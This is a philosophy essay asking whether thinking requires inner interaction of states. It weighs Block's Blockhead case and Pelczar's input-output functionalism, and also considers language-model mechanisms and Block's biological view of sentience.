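The demand for interaction is only one requirement for thinking, so it isn't liberal merely because an adding machine or Bolivia's economy can meet it. It would be chauvinist if something that thinks could fail it. The risk differs among the four versions, which run roughly from loose to strict:

- Joint production is the loosest. A lookup tree can meet it with one extra memory, so it is hard to imagine a thinker that couldn't.
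- Dependence over time requires later states to get their content from earlier ones, but it doesn't say by what rules. Both designs for drawing conclusions could meet it.
- A shared cause becomes a strict requirement if we insist on our own patterns. Martians might have no single state for "bald" because they classify heads differently. It would be fairer to require only that they have some states that serve many purposes.
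- Component structure is the strictest as Chalmers defines it, because each part of the state needs its own physical region. A mind might spread many beliefs over the same cells, as neural networks spread many features over the same activations. We could avoid excluding it by asking whether the beliefs can change separately, rather than where they are stored.

These versions also help in judging the system run by little men. The card shows one undivided state at a time, and every man had his instructions before the first light came on. The system is therefore like the machine that looks up each new running sum in a small table. It can return to the same state by different routes, but it has no separate states that combine, and no state gets its content from an earlier one. It fails every version except perhaps the one about shared causes, and it would fail them even if it were not made of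 people.

In a note, Block mentions a different device, in which a billion little men each simulate one of your neurons. He says intuition "seems to founder" here. This device would have separate parts that affect one another as your neurons do, so it could meet all four versions. The criterion therefore excludes the system that Block confidently doubts and allows the one he is less sure about. It concerns thinking, so it doesn't address his doubt about experience.

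The Martians who limit their calculation are a harder case, because if they did none at all, they would be Blockheads. Most of the differences Block describes don't affect whether inner states interact, but this one does if it goes far enough. A defender of the criterion therefore can't promise that every creature that behaves as we do will count as a thinker.

### Pelczar's causal argument

Pelczar thinks we should drop the inner requirement altogether. He offers two arguments for identifying cognitive properties, such as having beliefs and being intelligent, with input-output properties of the brain. These properties consist of the states of the brain's sensory and motor neurons, and the way the motor neurons' states depend on the earlier states of the sensory neurons. The causal argument is:

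1. Our cognitive features are the ones primarily responsible for our mindlike behaviour and dispositions.
2. The features primarily responsible for these are input-output features of our brains.
3. So our cognitive features are input-output features of our brains.

"Mindlike" behaviour is behaviour we normally take as evidence of a mind. Dispositions matter more than behaviour. An atheist who plays a believer on stage may act just like one, but is disposed to deny that God exists once the play is over. By "primarily responsible", Pelczar means that the features are typically the immediate causes of the behaviour and directly sustain the dispositions.

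A defender of the interaction criterion should reject the first premise. Pelczar presents it as a platitude, but the platitudes about belief don't imply that every belief immediately causes behaviour. In the library example, the belief that today is Sunday only indirectly causes someone to say that the library is shut, by helping to produce another belief. The most immediate causes of the answer are signals in the motor neurons, which nobody would call beliefs.

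Pelczar recognises that someone might place beliefs deeper in the brain. He replies that this objection is only as strong as the reasons for thinking anything deeper is necessary. But the library example supplies such a reason, because the relation between the two beliefs and the third is part of our ordinary idea of reasoning, and a description of inputs and outputs leaves it out.

### Pelczar's evolutionary argument

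The second argument begins from the idea that brains evolved to think, much as lungs evolved to breathe:

1. The primary evolved properties of our brains are cognitive properties.
2. The primary evolved properties of our brains are those by which they give our bodies advantageous dispositions to behave.
3. So our cognitive properties are the properties by which our brains give our bodies these dispositions.
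4. The properties by which our brains do this are their input-output properties.
5. So our cognitive properties are input-output properties of our brains.

Genes that build brains spread mainly because those brains make bodies behave in useful ways. Different wiring that produced the same behaviour would spread the genes about as well, apart from secondary matters such as energy use. Pelczar allows for an exception to the second premise, since brains also control breathing and body temperature, and he suggests limiting the first two premises to properties unrelated to such automatic processes.

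The first premise is again the one to reject, and Pelczar expects the most resistance there. Natural selection may have favoured thinking because it guides behaviour well, but that doesn't make thinking the same as guiding behaviour well. Birds' wings evolved because they generate lift. Flapping is one way to do that, but an aeroplane generates lift without flapping. If thinking is like lift, then anything that guides behaviour as well as a brain does must think. If it is like flapping, Blockhead could guide behaviour equally well without thinking. Pelczar concedes that the facts about what natural selection favoured are compatible with either view.

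### What would make an inner requirement reasonable?

Pelczar therefore tries to show that there is no good reason to require any inner structure. He argues that Blockhead's states do depend on one another, and he also considers Dennett's suggestion to Block that an intelligent system must avoid an exponential explosion of search. Blockhead's method is exponential. On a computer that performs a trillion steps a second, a method that needs 2ⁿ steps for an input of *n* digits would take about 40 billion years when *n* is 100, while a method that needs *n*² steps would take a hundred-millionth of a second.

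Pelczar answers that Blockhead might think in a wasteful way, just as warm-blooded animals regulate their body temperature even though they use more energy to do it than cold-blooded ones. If there were beings with more efficient brains than ours, that wouldn't show that we don't think. Pelczar gives much the same answer to Jens Kipper, who ties intelligence to data compression, because the point of compression is to save resources.

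These are good replies, but they don't affect the demand for interaction. An adding machine with heavy, badly oiled wheels wastes energy but still carries from one column to the next. We demand interaction because we judge whether a belief is rational, or whether an idea shows someone's intelligence, partly by which earlier thoughts led to it.

Another of Pelczar's cases might seem to count against inner requirements. Suppose part of your brain is in one state whenever you believe a claim, and in another whenever you believe the opposite. Surgeons switch it to the other state, and at the same moment change its connections so that the switch has no effect on the rest of your brain. Pelczar argues that your belief hasn't changed. He compares the part to a wooden rod that spins a magnet. If we loosen the rod, turning it no longer produces an electrical field.

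This seems right, but functionalists can agree, because a state that has lost its old connections no longer plays its old role. The case is a good objection to identifying a belief with whatever normally accompanies it in one part of the human brain, though it doesn't show that the connections are unimportant.

Pelczar's own view still uses people as the standard. He imagines an abandoned spacecraft full of living alien brains in vats, with no bodies and no clue to how the brains controlled their bodies. If the brains' inputs and outputs resembled nothing we know, he says, we couldn't say anything definite about what kinds of thoughts they had, because we have to start from our own case and work outwards. He points out that other functionalists have a similar problem. But he compares brains by their inputs and outputs instead of by what happens inside them, so Block's dilemma about inputs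 and outputs arises again.

### Is the machine's conversation the real problem?

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that Block's typing machine isn't intelligent, but in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) he argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, and that the example supports a version of behaviourism. He follows Ludwig Wittgenstein in holding that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside. If he is right, Block's machine gives us no reason to require any particular inner structure.

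No direct reply seems to have appeared in print, but Block discusses some ways the machine's conversation might differ from a person's. The machine can't talk about events after its programmers finished work, but Block answers that they could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who knows nothing of the last 25 years. McDermott notes that if two judges typed exactly the same remarks, the tree-searcher would give both the same replies, which they could detect only by comparing their conversations. That would be good evidence of a machine, but a person restored to the same state before each conversation might also repeat herself.

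Both differences disappear in Jones's Blockhead twin. Its tree includes whatever news Jones hears, and Jones, like the twin, lives only once. The twin would do whatever Jones would do, so if it doesn't think, its behaviour can't be the reason.

A defender of Ben-Yami's conclusion could say that behaviour includes more than the words someone produces. An actor who recites "Yes, I lied" isn't confessing, and perhaps the machine is only reciting too. But its reply would be a recital because somebody composed the line earlier and the machine looked it up. That is a fact about how the reply was produced, so anyone who relies on it is close to accepting psychologism. The argument also wouldn't apply to a table that arose by accident, since nobody would have composed its lines.

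Block gives an example in which learning about causes changes our verdict. A man plays two grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius, until we find out that he copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. (The philosopher Georges Rey told Block that this happened.) The moves are as good as before, but they are no longer evidence that the man is good at chess. A behaviourist can reply that the man's dispositions do differ from a genius's, because he would lose if he had to play one grandmaster alone. This is true of the man but, again, not of the Blockhead twin.

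### Unfamiliar mechanisms in language models

Beckmann and Queloz found that language models often use mechanisms very different from human ones, and that several may work on the same task in parallel. If thinking requires only interaction, neither finding counts against the models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one path leads directly from Dallas to Austin, but the states for Texas and "capital" still combine to produce an answer. Parallel paths would be a problem only if none of them contained states that acted on one another, as in a pure voting machine, and the objection would then be to the lack of interaction rather than the difference from people.

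If thinking requires likeness to human psychology, the difference does matter, but how much depends on how detailed the likeness must be. Block notes that psychofunctionalists haven't said whether the relevant theories should cover only people capable of world-weariness, all people, or all mammals. A theory that requires only that thinkers combine information to reach conclusions could cover the path through Texas, but one that requires carrying the one would exclude Claude's method of addition, along with people who check a bill in much the same way.

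Unfamiliar mechanisms can still matter as evidence. In the same paper, Block uses the principle that differences inside a system are reasons for doubt if our only reason to credit it with a mind is that someone built it to work as we do. Developers train language models to continue human writing, so a model's human-sounding replies are weaker evidence of thought than the conversation of Martians who developed independently of us. But experiments such as the one with the spider and the ant give us a separate reason to think that a model worked an answer out. For tasks that nobody has studied in this way, unfamiliar mechanisms should make us more cautious.

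We should also distinguish an unusual mechanism from a state that doesn't do what a belief does. The model that called a passage French but continued it in Spanish is an example of the second. That inconsistency would be a reason to doubt that the model had an ordinary belief about the language even if its mechanisms were just like ours, and the same would be true of a Martian. The reason isn't decisive, because people are inconsistent in similar ways. Pelczar mentions racists and misogynists who sincerely but wrongly think they believe in equality.

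### Block's emphasis on biology

The most restrictive view that Pelczar discusses requires a living body. In June 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient and that he knew a person when he talked to one. Block responded on Twitter that we are sure of sentience only in systems that process information mainly by converting electrical signals to chemical ones and back. "We would be foolish to suppose that fact is unimportant," he wrote.

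Pelczar calls this position organicism and cites a 2025 paper by Block, *Can only meat machines be conscious?*, as its latest defence. As Pelczar defines it, organicism holds that even an artificial brain running exactly the same algorithms as a human brain would not support a conscious, intelligent mind. Meeting all four versions of the interaction criterion would therefore not be enough. Organicism would also exclude Martians with no comparable biology, however rich their processing. Pelczar distinguishes organicism from Rosa Cao's view that biology matters only because other materials can't perform the same functions.

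Pelczar reads Block's remark about LaMDA as setting a condition for mental properties in general, but the remark concerns only sentience. In 1978, Block had already suggested that the character of experience depends on the physiology or chemistry of our information processing, while accepting that a system of little men could have beliefs. Someone can therefore hold that experience requires biology and still accept that a non-biological machine could think.
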